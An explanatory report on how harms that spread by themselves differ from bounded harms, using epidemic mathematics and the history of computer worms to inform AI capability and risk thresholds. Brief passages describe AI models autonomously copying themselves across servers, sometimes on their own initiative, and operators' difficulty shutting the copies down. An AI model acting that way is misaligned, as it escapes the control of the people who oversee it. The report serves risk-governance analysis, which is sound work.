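# Self-propagating and bounded harms as a basis for AI risk thresholds

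## What separates a harm that spreads by itself from one that is bounded?

A harm is self-propagating if one case causes further cases without a new act by whoever started it. Examples include contagious disease and computer worms, which are malicious programs that copy themselves from one machine to another. A bounded harm is one that cannot exceed the number of uses times the most damage one use can do. Telephone fraud is bounded because the fraudster has to deceive each victim in turn, so the losses stop when the fraudster stops calling.

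The difference matters for the governance of artificial intelligence (AI). Developers test their models for dangerous abilities, and at some level of ability they add safeguards or hold back a release. Some of those abilities could help start a process that spreads, while others do damage only one use at a time, so the same rule may not suit both.

For a bounded harm the definition amounts to an inequality:

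H ≤ N × h

The total from a bounded harm is at most the number of uses multiplied by the most harm a single use can do. If a gang defrauds 500 people and nobody loses more than $20,000, the losses come to at most $10 million. When a harm spreads by itself, the number of acts does not limit the total in this way, because one act may be enough to start all the harm that follows.

Both kinds of harm have a limit. For a bounded harm, it depends on the acts of the people who do the harm, while for a self-propagating harm it depends on the size of the population that the harm can reach. An epidemic eventually runs out of people to infect, and a worm runs out of vulnerable computers. How close an outbreak comes to that limit depends largely on the reproduction number (R), the average number of new cases that one case causes.

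The literature has no settled terms for self-propagating and bounded harms, so this report uses those labels for convenience. The closest published distinction is in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, where Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) contrast "localized non-spreading impacts" with "propagating impacts resulting in irreversible and widespread damage". They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is good enough for localized impacts, because the harm from a miscalculation is itself bounded. Their wording ties spread to permanence and global scale, but these features don't always occur together. A common cold, for example, spreads, but nearly everyone recovers.

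*In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026) classes propagation as a "meta-harm", a factor that shapes how harm unfolds without being a harm itself. It also lists feedback loops separately from scalability, by which it means that small harms become severe when they recur across a population, though a worm would fit under either heading.

### Sorting the cases

Three questions sort most examples: what multiplies, who does the work for each new victim, and what ends the process.

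| Case | What multiplies | Who does the work for each new victim | What ends it | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud carried out with a chatbot | Nothing | The fraudster, with the software's help | The fraudster stops or loses access | Bounded |
| Chemical agent | Nothing | The attacker, at each release | The agent disperses or breaks down | Bounded |
| Contagious pathogen | An organism or virus | Infected people, mostly without knowing it | Immunity, isolation, treatment | Self-propagating |
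| Computer worm | Code | Infected computers, sometimes with a click from the victim | Software fixes, or no vulnerable machines left | Self-propagating |
| Model that copies itself | Model weights (the trained parameters) | The model | No more computers to run on, or operators who find and shut down the copies | Self-propagating |
| Persuasive message | Text | The sender, or readers who pass it on | Readers lose interest | Either |

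Automation alone does not move a case down the table. With a single instruction, a fraudster can have a chatbot write to a million people overnight and defraud many of them. But none of the victims causes anyone else to lose money. The inequality holds, with N as the number of messages, and the losses end soon after the chatbot stops sending them.

A rule written for "biological weapons" as a class covers both self-propagating and bounded harms. *Biological Agents*, a hazard description from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, names anthrax, botulinum toxin and plague as agents that can kill many people in a short time, and adds that agents capable of secondary transmission can lead to epidemics. Botulinum toxin is a poison and does not spread from person to person, whereas plague in the lungs spreads by coughing. WHO's *Deliberate events* (2024) covers a similar range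 under one heading, from the poisoning of a single person to releases that start epidemics.

Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, define a worm as malicious software that can propagate between systems without the attacker having to compromise each one separately. Many early worms travelled by email and spread only when a recipient opened an attachment, but the harm still counts as self-propagating because the attacker did not have to act again. The part of a worm that spreads is distinct from its payload, which does what the attacker wants on the infected machine. Weaver, Paxson and colleagues, in *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms*, therefore classify worms by payload as well as by how they find targets, what carries them and what activates them.

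*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey of company policies by the evaluation group METR, describes autonomous replication as the ability of models to copy themselves across servers, manage their own deployment and earn revenue to keep running. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) distinguishes two ways this can begin. A person can release a self-replicating agent on purpose, or an agent can start to replicate on its own initiative. The difference does not affect the sorting questions, since no one has to act again in either case. It matters a good deal for testing, because a deliberate release depends only on what the model can do, while an unprompted start also depends on the model's propensity, meaning how likely it is to replicate without instructions.

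Persuasive messages are the hardest case to classify. A chatbot that talks people into a false belief one at a time does bounded harm, however persuasive it is. A rumour that readers forward to their friends spreads more like the emailed worm, except that readers choose to forward it and may know exactly what they are sending.

### Leaked exploits and open models

In two further cases people do the copying, and the answers to the three questions pull in different directions.

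An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to gain access to or control of a computer. In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed. Halstead and Righetti recount that within two months attackers had used them in two worms, WannaCry and NotPetya. Someone had to obtain the exploits, build a worm around them and release it, so the exploits did not spread by themselves. But after publishing them, the leakers needed to do nothing more, and they could neither limit nor know how many times the exploits were used.

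A harm spreads by itself if one case causes another, and is bounded if not. WannaCry did not cause NotPetya. A single leak made both possible, much as one contaminated well can sicken a whole village without any villager infecting another. The leak itself is best treated as a bounded harm with an N that nobody can count, and each resulting worm as a self-propagating harm. Testers who find that an AI model can write powerful exploits cannot tell from this which kind of harm will follow, because a spy could use the same code to break into one computer, or a worm could use it to spread to millions.

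An open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, raises a similar problem. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, estimate the harm from misuse in a form close to the inequality above:

expected harm = attempts × probability of success × harm per success

They then multiply the result by a factor for how the developer releases the model. Access through a public online interface counts as 1, and restricted access counts as less. Open weights can count as more, because people can copy the model, retrain it, strip out its safety features and build it into automated tools. They thus treat copying as a multiplier on a bounded harm, which seems right, though incomplete. Copying the weights does not itself hurt anybody, and each misuse still requires a person to decide on it.

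The multiplier does not account for whether a developer who regrets a release can undo it. A company can close an account or withdraw an online service, but it cannot recall files that thousands of strangers hold and can pass on. An open-weight model is like the leaked exploit in that it depends on people to spread it, but it is closer to the pathogen in that its developer cannot end the spread.

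### Spread is not the same as size

A bounded harm can still be large. A nuclear weapon can destroy a city, but its harm is bounded because it explodes only once. Joy (2000) used a similar example in *Why the future doesn't need us*, an early popular statement of the distinction. Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, was writing about robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines. He contrasted a bomb, which "is blown up only once", with a self-replicating robot, which can become many.

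Many modest acts can also add up to a large total harm. Anterola and colleagues use an order-of-magnitude figure of about $500 billion a year for the worldwide cost of cybercrime, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The figure includes spending on defence and does not exclude worms. Halstead and Righetti rank NotPetya among the most damaging cyberattacks ever, but the cost they give for it, roughly $10 billion, is about a fiftieth of that annual figure.

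A worm may do little to the machines it infects. Melissa, in 1999, caused trouble only through the network traffic it created. The Storm Worm did not directly damage infected systems either, but its controllers used them to attack websites. How much harm a spreading process does depends on its payload and on what relies on the infected systems, and both can change. In 2000, Joy thought that replication on computer networks could at worst disable machines and interrupt services, but by 2017 such interruptions could cost billions.

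### Thresholds and frameworks

A capability threshold is a level of model ability, chosen in advance, at which a developer or regulator requires set safeguards. If tests show that a model has reached that level, the developer puts the safeguards in place before going further. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call capability an imperfect proxy for risk, easier to measure but only one factor alongside the number and willingness of malicious users and how well society has prepared. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, gave 166 experts a definition that included the safeguards as well as the ability, and warned that others use the term for the ability alone. They reserved "red line" for an ability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards. Three participants in a parallel public consultation named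 self-replication as one. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also treats self-replication as a possible red line, but sets the threshold itself several levels earlier to leave a margin of safety.

A risk threshold is a stated limit on the likelihood and size of harm, however the harm arises. Older industries have long used them. Koessler and colleagues cite the US aviation rule that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulation treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in ten thousand and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Nobody can yet estimate the risks of AI nearly that precisely. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend deciding how much risk is tolerable, modeling the paths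 by which a capability could lead to harm, using the result to help set a capability threshold, and relying mainly on that threshold for decisions.

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities it tests for and what it does when they appear. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies committed to publishing such policies. By December 2025 twelve had done so, and nine of those policies contained capability thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Reaching a threshold can oblige the company to pause deployment or tighten the security around its model, as *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) explains. Explicit risk thresholds are much rarer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI's policy 0% on whether it states its risk tolerance as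 a numerical probability combined with a numerical severity.

### The question at equal expected harm

Suppose one ability of a model leads to a thousand extra frauds a year, each causing $100,000 in losses, and another creates a one percent chance each year of a computer worm that does $10 billion in damage. The expected harm is $100 million a year in both cases, so a threshold based only on expected harm treats them alike.

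Koessler and colleagues found that many regulators in other industries set separate limits for accidents that kill a single person and for those that kill a group at once. These limits depend on the size of the event rather than on whether it spreads, so they would apply just as well to a one percent chance of a $10 billion act of sabotage that doesn't spread.

The sabotage is therefore the better comparison for the worm. If the two are equally likely and would cause equal losses, the remaining questions are how far anyone can trust the estimate for a process that feeds on itself, and whether anyone can stop that process partway. The dispute is over whether self-propagation alone should lower the level of ability at which safeguards begin, or change the rule on who may have the model and in what form.

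## Why do small changes in the rate of spread make large changes in harm?

When the reproduction number (R) of a self-propagating harm is close to 1, a small rise can turn a handful of cases into an epidemic.

### The threshold at R = 1

Suppose that one infected person infects R others on average, that each of them infects R more, and so on. After g rounds there are R^g new cases on average. If R is below 1, each round tends to be smaller than the one before, and the chain always dies out. The average total, counting the first case (the seed), is:

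1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R)

In a population too large to run out of hosts, one seed therefore leads to a total of 2 cases at R = 0.5, 10 at R = 0.9 and 100 at R = 0.99. Raising R by 10%, from 0.9 to 0.99, multiplies the total by ten.

Above 1 the sum has no limit, so something else has to end the outbreak. In *A Contribution to the Mathematical Theory of Epidemics*, Kermack and McKendrick (1927) worked out what that could be. They asked why large epidemics break out without a cause that seems big enough to explain them, and whether an epidemic stops only when nobody is left to infect. In the simplest version of their model, people are susceptible, ill, or removed by recovery or death. New infections occur at a rate proportional to the number of ill people times the number of susceptible people, and ill people recover or die at a constant rate.

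The number of ill people then grows only while the density of susceptible people is above a threshold. Below that density, an ill person is more likely to recover or die than to infect somebody else. In modern terms, R at the start is the initial density of susceptible people divided by the threshold density, so the threshold is R = 1.

An epidemic uses up susceptible people as it grows, and it starts to shrink once their density falls to the threshold. But the many people still ill at that point go on infecting others. Kermack and McKendrick showed that a small epidemic leaves the density of susceptible people about as far below the threshold as it started above it, so it infects roughly twice the initial excess. If a city of a million is exactly at the threshold and the disease becomes 1 percent more infectious, about 20,000 people catch it. Kermack and McKendrick suggested that this sensitivity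 might help explain the "apparently sporadic occurrence of large epidemics, from very little apparent cause".

For larger epidemics the doubling rule is too crude, and the final-size equation takes its place. Let z be the share of the population that the epidemic eventually infects. If infected people spread the disease at random, each member of the population receives Rz infectious contacts on average, and the chance of receiving none at all is exp(−Rz). Everyone else becomes infected, so:

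z = 1 − exp(−Rz)

The solution is about 0.14 at R = 1.08, 0.58 at R = 1.5 and 0.80 at R = 2. It never reaches 1, so an epidemic ends with some susceptible people still uninfected.

These equations describe averages over large numbers, but an outbreak that starts from a single case depends heavily on luck. Mathematicians treat this early stage as a branching process, in which each case produces a random number of new ones. Even when R is above 1, an outbreak may die out because the first few cases happen to infect nobody. Miller (2018), in *A primer on the use of probability generating functions*, calls it a common misconception that an epidemic is inevitable when R is above 1. In Miller's simulations, outbreaks were either small or large, with very few in between.

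An outbreak dies out early only if every chain of infection that the first case starts also dies out. If the number of new cases per case follows a Poisson distribution (the pattern produced by many small, independent chances), the chance of a large outbreak satisfies the same equation as z. At R = 2, for example, the first case has an 80 percent chance of starting a large outbreak, and a large outbreak infects 80 percent of the population.

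### A worked example

Suppose a million computers have the same unpatched flaw, and a worm reaches them at random. An infected machine infects 0.9 others on average before its owner cleans it, and a cleaned machine cannot catch the worm again. In about 41 percent of releases the first machine infects no others, but the average release infects 10 machines.

If R rises by 20 percent, from 0.9 to 1.08, about 86 percent of releases still die out, after infecting 13 machines on average. The other 14 percent spread widely and infect roughly 140,000 machines each. The average number of infected machines across all releases rises from 10 to about 21,000.

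| R | Chance that one seed starts a large outbreak | Machines infected in a large outbreak | Average over all releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | – | 2 |
| 0.9 | None | – | 10 |
| 1.08 | 14% | 144,000 | 21,000 |
| 1.5 | 58% | 583,000 | 340,000 |
| 2 | 80% | 797,000 | 635,000 |

A bounded harm has no such jump. If the fraud gang described earlier found 20 percent more victims, the upper limit on the victims' losses would also rise by 20 percent, from $10 million to $12 million.

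Harm is extremely sensitive to R only when R is near 1. A 20 percent rise from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the average total from 2 machines to 2.5. The same percentage rise from 2 to 2.4 makes a large outbreak only about 10 percent bigger, because most of the machines would have caught the worm anyway. An improvement in a worm therefore matters most when it raises R above 1, and a developer who knows only that a new AI model makes worms "20 percent better" at spreading cannot tell whether the extra harm is trivial or enormous.

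The same steepness helps defenders. At R = 1.08, patching about 75,000 of the million machines in advance brings R down to 1 and rules out a large outbreak. At R = 2, defenders would have to patch half the machines to get the same result. If an attacker instead had to break into each machine by hand, patching would protect only the patched machines.

### Uneven transmission

When each case causes an average of two new cases, nearly everyone may infect about two people, or most may infect nobody while a few infect dozens. Miller compared two diseases with this average (R = 2). In the first, the number of people each case infected followed a Poisson distribution. In the second, each case infected either three people or none. Large outbreaks reached the same share of the population with both diseases, but the second disease was less likely to start one. The chance works out to 63 percent, compared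 with 80 percent for the first.

Real diseases can spread far more unevenly than that. *Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence* (2005) drew attention to severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), in which some patients infected unusually large numbers of others. With so much variation, most introductions of a disease die out. The few that survive usually do so because a superspreader infected many people early on, which also makes them grow explosively.

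Epidemiologists measure how unevenly a disease spreads with a dispersion parameter, k, which is lower when transmission is more uneven. *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* (2020) put k at about 0.1 for an R of 2.5, which suggests that roughly 10 percent of infected people caused 80 percent of the spread. In a branching process with those values, 72 percent of cases infect nobody, and a single introduction has a 14 percent chance of starting a large outbreak. If the number of people each case infects followed a Poisson distribution with the same R, that chance would be 89 percent.

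If the worm in the example spread this unevenly, the chance of a large outbreak at R = 1.08 would drop from 14 percent to about 1.4 percent. A large outbreak would still infect about 140,000 machines, as long as all machines were equally vulnerable.

It also makes a good record less reassuring. Ten introductions of a disease with R = 2.5 and k = 0.1 would all die out about 22 percent of the time. An observer who saw only these might conclude that the disease could not spread, even though an eleventh introduction could start an epidemic.

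Variation in transmission can also produce sizeable clusters when R is below 1. *Quantifying superspreading for COVID-19 using Poisson mixture distributions* (2021) notes that even large outbreaks can occur in this range. These outbreaks eventually die out. *Same R0, Different Risk*, a study of drug-resistant bacteria in intensive care units, models two patterns of transmission that share an R of 0.908 but differ in how unevenly patients pass the bacteria on. It compares their chances of reaching five colonized patients before dying out, but does not count reaching five as lasting establishment, because both chains eventually go extinct. A cluster of cases is therefore weak evidence that R has passed 1.

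### Networks

The equations so far assume that an infected machine is equally likely to reach any other. That is reasonable for a worm that tries addresses at random, but an email worm spreads through people's contacts, and some people have far more contacts than others.

*Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, 2001) begins with a puzzle in the records of 814 computer viruses from 1996 to 2000. Most strains disappeared within a couple of months. The rest had typical lifetimes of 6 to 14 months, even though antivirus software was usually available within days or weeks, and they infected only a tiny fraction of computers. In the standard model, a virus can stay that rare for so long only if its rate of spread is barely above the threshold, and it would be an odd coincidence if that were true of every long-lived virus.

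Their explanation was that the viruses spread over a scale-free network, in which most computers have few connections and a small number have a great many. A highly connected computer, or hub, is both more likely to catch a virus and able to pass it to more machines. They simulated networks of up to 8.5 million computers, which could catch a virus again after someone cleaned them, and found no threshold at all. A virus could persist at any rate of spread, however low. But at low rates it stayed rare. Their approximate formula for the share of computers infected at any one time is:

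share infected ≈ 2 × exp(−1 / 3λ)

Here λ is the rate at which a virus crosses a single connection, divided by the rate at which owners clean their machines. The share of machines infected is about 7 percent at λ = 0.1 and 0.25 percent at λ = 0.05, so halving the rate of spread cuts the number of infected machines by a factor of 28. If every computer had exactly six connections, which is the average here, the virus would die out at both rates.

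The threshold disappears completely only in infinitely large networks. For finite ones, *Epidemic dynamics in finite size scale-free networks* (2002) gives the threshold as the average number of connections per node divided by the average of the squared number of connections. Because of the squaring, a few hubs, or nodes with many connections, can greatly lower the threshold. Suppose that 990 computers have 4 connections each and 10 have 400. The average is about 8, but the threshold is about 25 times lower than if every computer had 8. *Graph Theory and Networks in Biology*, a review, reports that the threshold is at least ten times lower in scale-free networks of more than 1,000 nodes than in uniform ones. Another review, *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014), cautions against ignoring uneven connections just because finite networks have a threshold.

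An estimate of the danger point based on average connectivity will therefore be too high, possibly by a wide margin. It is less clear how far this applies to newer malicious software, because the evidence comes from viruses of the 1990s, many of which spread through email attachments.

### Doubling time and response time

R is a number of cases per case, so it does not show how fast an outbreak grows. For that one also needs the generation time, the interval between one infection and the next ones it causes. If every generation takes the same time, then:

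doubling time = generation time × ln 2 / ln R

With a generation time of three days, cases double every three days at R = 2 but only every 27 days at R = 1.08. If a generation took a minute, cases would double every minute at R = 2. Infections by some real computer worms have doubled in minutes or less.

The damage depends on how many times the number of cases doubles before defenders respond. If cases double every three days and the response takes 30 days, there are ten doublings, and one case becomes about 1,000. If the response took 15 days, there would be only about 32. If cases doubled every two days instead of three, there would be nearly 33,000 after 30 days.

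By contrast, a fraudster who deceives ten people a day has 300 victims after 30 days, and 330 if the police take three days longer. The same three days double the number of infected machines. A slow response to a bounded harm therefore adds a roughly predictable amount of damage, whereas each further day of a spreading harm adds more than the last until the hosts begin to run out.

Outbreaks that survive their first few generations also grow larger than the doubling formula predicts. That formula gives the average over all introductions, including the many that have died out. Miller gives the average size of the surviving outbreaks, which is larger because the same number of cases is shared among fewer outbreaks. With Poisson variation, surviving outbreaks end up about a quarter larger than the overall average at R = 2, but about seven times the average at R = 1.08. Defenders only have to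 deal with the survivors, so a plan based on average growth will tend to be late.

Harm continues for a while after a response begins. Suppose defenders find 1,000 newly infected machines and cut R to 0.5. By the formula for chains below the threshold, those machines will lead to about 2,000 cases, including the original 1,000. If the response cuts R only to 0.9, the total will be about 10,000. The strength of a response therefore matters as well as its speed, since many more cases will follow over a long period if R is just below 1.

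### The record of epidemic deaths

If most outbreaks die out but a few grow very large, those few should account for most of the harm, and the historical record fits this. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, collected estimates of deaths in 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed at least 1,000 people. The median toll was 76,000 and the average was 4.9 million. The Black Death killed about 137.5 million people, nearly two fifths of the total.

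They concluded that the distribution has a fat tail, meaning that the probability of exceeding a large death toll falls only as a power of that toll. They estimated its tail parameter at 1.62, with a standard error of 0.52. At 1.62, an epidemic is about two thirds as likely to exceed twice a large death toll as to exceed the toll itself. Any value above 1 implies an infinite average, so the mean of past epidemics never stabilizes, however many are recorded.

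Deaths cannot be infinite, because no epidemic can kill more people than are alive. Cirillo and Taleb therefore transformed the data to account for a ceiling at the world population, then 7.7 billion, and calculated a finite "shadow mean". For epidemics with more than about 200,000 deaths, this mean was 20.1 million, compared with 13.9 million in the raw data. The tail parameter stayed above 1 when they altered every death toll at random by up to 20 percent and when they dropped up to seven epidemics at a time. They advised against comparing epidemics with car accidents or falls from ladders, and recommended basing precautions on extremes instead of the average forecast of an epidemic model.

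The main published criticism is that the data can't support such a specific claim. Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, fitted a log-normal distribution to the same 72 epidemics. A log-normal is also highly skewed, but its average is finite. Artificial data drawn from the fitted log-normal looked just like the real data on both of the main tests Cirillo and Taleb used. A power law adequately described the 21 largest epidemics, but it also adequately described the largest values in the artificial data.

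A longer paper, *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020), adds that the list is badly incomplete. The Black Death is its only entry between 750 and 1450, while 11 of the 72 epidemics began in or after 2008. Corral names ten missing Spanish epidemics that each killed more than 10,000 people. Dropping entries at random, as Cirillo and Taleb did, cannot correct for a list that already leaves out smaller and older epidemics.

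This objection seems right about the infinite average, and the standard error of 0.52 already allowed for a finite one. But it barely reduces the apparent danger of epidemics. If an epidemic has killed a million people, the fitted log-normal gives an expected final toll of about 109 million. Corral calls that figure exaggerated, and the 18 recorded epidemics with at least a million deaths killed about 21 million people on average. Corral still concludes that the risk can be enormous under either distribution.

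Corral also gives a theoretical reason to expect a fat tail. In a simple branching process, outbreak sizes follow a power law only when R is exactly 1. This would rarely happen by chance, but societies react to large epidemics, and a reaction that is just strong enough brings R down to about 1. The outbreak then neither explodes nor dies out, and its final size is very hard to predict. Corral describes this argument as highly idealized.

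A fat tail does not by itself show that a harm spreads from case to case, since Cirillo and Taleb say that deaths in war and losses from failures inside financial firms are similarly erratic. Disease records also cannot be used to estimate the tail for computer worms or AI systems that copy themselves. But wherever a harm can spread, the average of past events can be a poor guide to the next one, because that average may depend mostly on whether the sample includes a catastrophe.

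### Why R is hard to know in advance

R depends on both the spreading agent and its environment. The same disease can spread in a crowded city and die out in a village, which is why Kermack and McKendrick expressed their threshold as a population density. For infections that pass through a second species, as malaria passes through mosquitoes, they found that an epidemic depends on the product of the two population densities, so neither population has a threshold of its own. A worm's R likewise depends on how many machines have the flaw it exploits, how those machines connect and how quickly their owners install updates. When developers test whether an AI model can write a worm, they examine the agent but not its environment, which can change from one month to the next.

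R also falls during an outbreak. The final-size equation accounts for the loss of susceptible hosts but not for people who stay at home or administrators who disconnect their networks, so it overestimates the size of an outbreak when the response is fast and effective. It can also be inaccurate because it relies on Kermack and McKendrick's assumptions that everyone is equally susceptible at first and that one infection gives complete immunity. The second assumption fails if someone restores an infected computer without fixing the flaw, because the worm can then infect it again.

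Even with data from a real outbreak, estimates of R can be very imprecise. *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* estimated R and k together from early case counts and found a likely range for R of 1.4 to 12, though the data did little to constrain the upper end. Estimates of k can also depend heavily on which cases are included. In *An open-access database of infectious disease transmission trees to explore superspreader epidemiology* (2022), estimates of k rose by a factor of about ten when the analysis left out the last known cases in each chain, whose further infections may have gone unrecorded.

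Better records make a good estimate possible. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith (2013), in *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity from the Size Distribution*, studied monkeypox in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where people caught it from animals and then passed it on in short chains. When R is below 1, a chain averages 1/(1 − R) cases, so they could use the chains recorded from 1980 to 1984 to estimate R at 0.30, with a 95 percent interval from 0.21 to 0.42. Detailed tracing of who infected whom gave the same value. They also tested how often such data would lead to the false conclusion that R had changed. With 100 or more chains, this happened about 5 percent of the time when they estimated the unevenness of transmission from the data, but 11 to 16 percent of the time when they assumed transmission was more even than it was.

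Before the first release of a worm or pathogen, there are no chains of infection to count, so an estimate of R has to come from a model of how the agent will behave in an environment where nobody has tested it. Close to the threshold, even a very good model may not be accurate enough to predict the harm. In the worked example of a million machines, an estimate of R = 1 that is accurate to within 10 percent covers everything from an average of 10 infected machines to an outbreak that infects 176,000.

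## What does the history of computer worms show?

Researchers have measured several computer worms after their release, but nobody can measure a worm's reproduction number beforehand. Some worms reached most of the world's vulnerable computers within minutes or hours. Most did limited damage, though in several cases this was due more to the worm's design than to anything defenders did.

| Worm | Year | Machines infected | Speed | What limited the harm |
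|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm | 1988 | Up to 6,000 | Thousands overnight | University experts removed it within days |
| Code Red | 2001 | 359,000 | Doubled about every 37 minutes | Its code told it to stop at midnight |
| Slammer | 2003 | At least 75,000 | Doubled every 8.5 seconds | It had no harmful payload and ran out of machines |
| Conficker | 2008 | About 10 million | No good estimate | Its makers were afraid to use it |
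| WannaCry | 2017 | About 230,000 | Doubled about every 1.2 hours | A researcher triggered a kill switch in its code |
| NotPetya | 2017 | About 670,000 | No good estimate | It could not jump between separate networks |

### The Morris worm and Code Red

In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a short program onto the Internet, which then connected about 60,000 computers. According to GAO (1989), the auditor of the US Congress, it reportedly infected up to 6,000 of them within hours. It did no permanent damage, but it kept copying itself until the machines had little capacity left for anything else. University experts removed it from most sites in two days, although they had trouble sharing warnings and fixes, and no organization was responsible for the security of the Internet as a whole. GAO said that with a few changes, the program could have caused widespread damage.

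Code Red attacked Microsoft's web server software in July 2001, 16 days after Microsoft had released a patch, a software update that fixed the flaw the worm exploited. The first version spread slowly for a week because every infected machine tried the same list of addresses, and so mostly found machines that already had the worm or could not catch it. A second version, which appeared on 19 July, tried different addresses from each machine but was otherwise identical. Moore, Shannon and Brown (2002), in *Code-Red*, counted more than 359,000 infected machines in less than 14 hours. A developer or regulator who had judged the worm by its first week would have badly underestimated it.

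Moore and colleagues counted the infections by watching a mostly empty block of addresses that made up 1/256 of the Internet. A machine that tried to contact unused addresses in the block was probably infected. This method can overcount infected machines because many machines change address. In August 2001, two million addresses sent out the worm over two weeks, but no more than about 143,000 were active in any ten-minute period.

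The July outbreak ended because the worm was programmed to stop spreading at midnight and attack the White House website, not because defenders stopped it. The news media reported that it would start spreading again on 1 August, but in the last week of July the number of patched machines grew by only about 1.5 percent a day. On 1 August the worm returned and infected about 275,000 machines by the end of the day. The patched share of the machines infected in July rose substantially only after that, from 32 to 64 percent.

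### Slammer

Slammer began to spread on 25 January 2003. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimated that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second, during the first minute. At that rate, one infected machine would become 75,000 in a little over two minutes. Growth slowed after about three minutes because the worm's traffic clogged the connections it needed to spread, but the worm still infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

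Many network operators began to block Slammer's traffic within an hour. In 1988, more than six hours passed after the release of the Morris worm before a Harvard researcher warned that there "may be a virus loose on the Internet". But the quick response to Slammer did not limit the number of infections, because the worm had already reached nearly every machine it could. If it had spread at Code Red's rate, doubling every 37 minutes, the number of infected machines would have tripled in an hour. Moore and colleagues concluded that only automatic defences could contain a worm as fast as Slammer.

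Slammer was also unusually easy to block because it used a channel that carried little important traffic. Operators could close that channel with almost no disruption. If the worm had used the channels that carry ordinary web pages, blocking it could have done more harm than the worm did.

Slammer exploited a flaw that Microsoft had patched in 2002. The worm had no harmful payload, but its traffic alone disrupted services. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) lists cancelled flights, cash machines that stopped working and data terminals that failed at an emergency call centre in Washington state. Moore and colleagues expected a worm with a destructive payload, or one that attacked more popular software, to do far more damage.

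Slammer spread about 260 times as fast as Code Red but probably infected fewer machines, because fewer had the flaw. But its speed put smaller groups of machines at risk. A worm that tries addresses at random rarely hits a vulnerable machine when only 20,000 exist, so security experts had not worried much about software with so few users. At Slammer's pace, a worm could infect all 20,000 in under an hour.

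### Conficker, WannaCry and NotPetya

Conficker, a worm made by a Ukrainian criminal group, infected about 10 million machines from 2008 onwards. The group wanted a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to make money. But the worm spread so far that it drew the attention of security experts around the world, and Halstead and Righetti report that its makers never used it for a major attack because they feared prosecution. In this case, losing control of the worm's spread led to less harm.

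WannaCry, which the US government blames on North Korea, appeared on 12 May 2017 and infected about 230,000 machines in roughly seven hours. It encrypted files and demanded a ransom, but first it checked whether a meaningless web address led to a live page. A security researcher, Marcus Hutchins, registered the address for a small fee. After that, most copies of the worm found a live page and did not encrypt the machine, and the spread slowed sharply.

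It is unclear why the worm's creators included this kill switch. Hutchins has suggested that they released the worm by accident before it was ready. Kryptos Logic, a security company, claimed that the switch prevented 14 to 16 million infections, though that total includes repeat infections of the same machines. A response after seven hours helped against a worm that doubled every 1.2 hours, but it would have been useless against Slammer. The defence also depended on a mistake that another attacker might not repeat.

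NotPetya, released by Russia on 27 June 2017, spread beyond Ukraine, its intended target. The attackers hid it in accounting software that 80 percent of Ukrainian companies used, and it then spread inside each company's network. It could not jump between separate networks, which should have kept it mostly in Ukraine, but some multinational companies had linked their Ukrainian offices to their other networks. At the shipping company Maersk, the accounting software was on a single computer in Ukraine, and the worm came close to wiping all the company's data. One essential server in Ghana survived only because a power cut had taken it offline. The worm also hit many companies in Russia.

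About three quarters of the infections were in Ukraine. An official there said the worm had disabled a tenth of the country's computers, half of them beyond repair. The estimate of 670,000 infections worldwide is weak because it rests on what one anonymous security expert saw while helping Ukrainian companies recover.

Microsoft had released a patch for the flaws behind both worms in March 2017, but many organizations had not installed it. NotPetya could also steal passwords from an infected machine and use them to enter patched ones, so one unpatched computer could put an otherwise patched network at risk.

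### Worms in software packages

Programmers build much of their software from packages, ready-made pieces of code that they download from public registries. In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm, the main registry for the JavaScript programming language. It stole login credentials from developers who had installed an infected package, then published infected versions of the packages those developers maintained. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, reported that the worm had compromised more than 500 packages. A second wave followed in November.

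Shai-Hulud relied on the trust that programmers place in one another's code, so it did not need a powerful exploit. The usual advice to install updates quickly could even help it spread. But all the packages passed through one registry, whose operator could remove infected versions for everyone at once, whereas nobody had that power over the machines that Slammer and WannaCry infected.

### What the worms cost

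Researchers can count infected machines from network traffic, but they have no comparable way to measure economic damage. Halstead and Righetti examined a dataset of major cyberattacks since 1998 compiled by the researcher Tom Johansmeyer, in which 17 of the 21 attacks were worms. The dataset includes damage estimates of $65 billion for SoBig (2003) and $67 billion for MyDoom (2004), both email worms.

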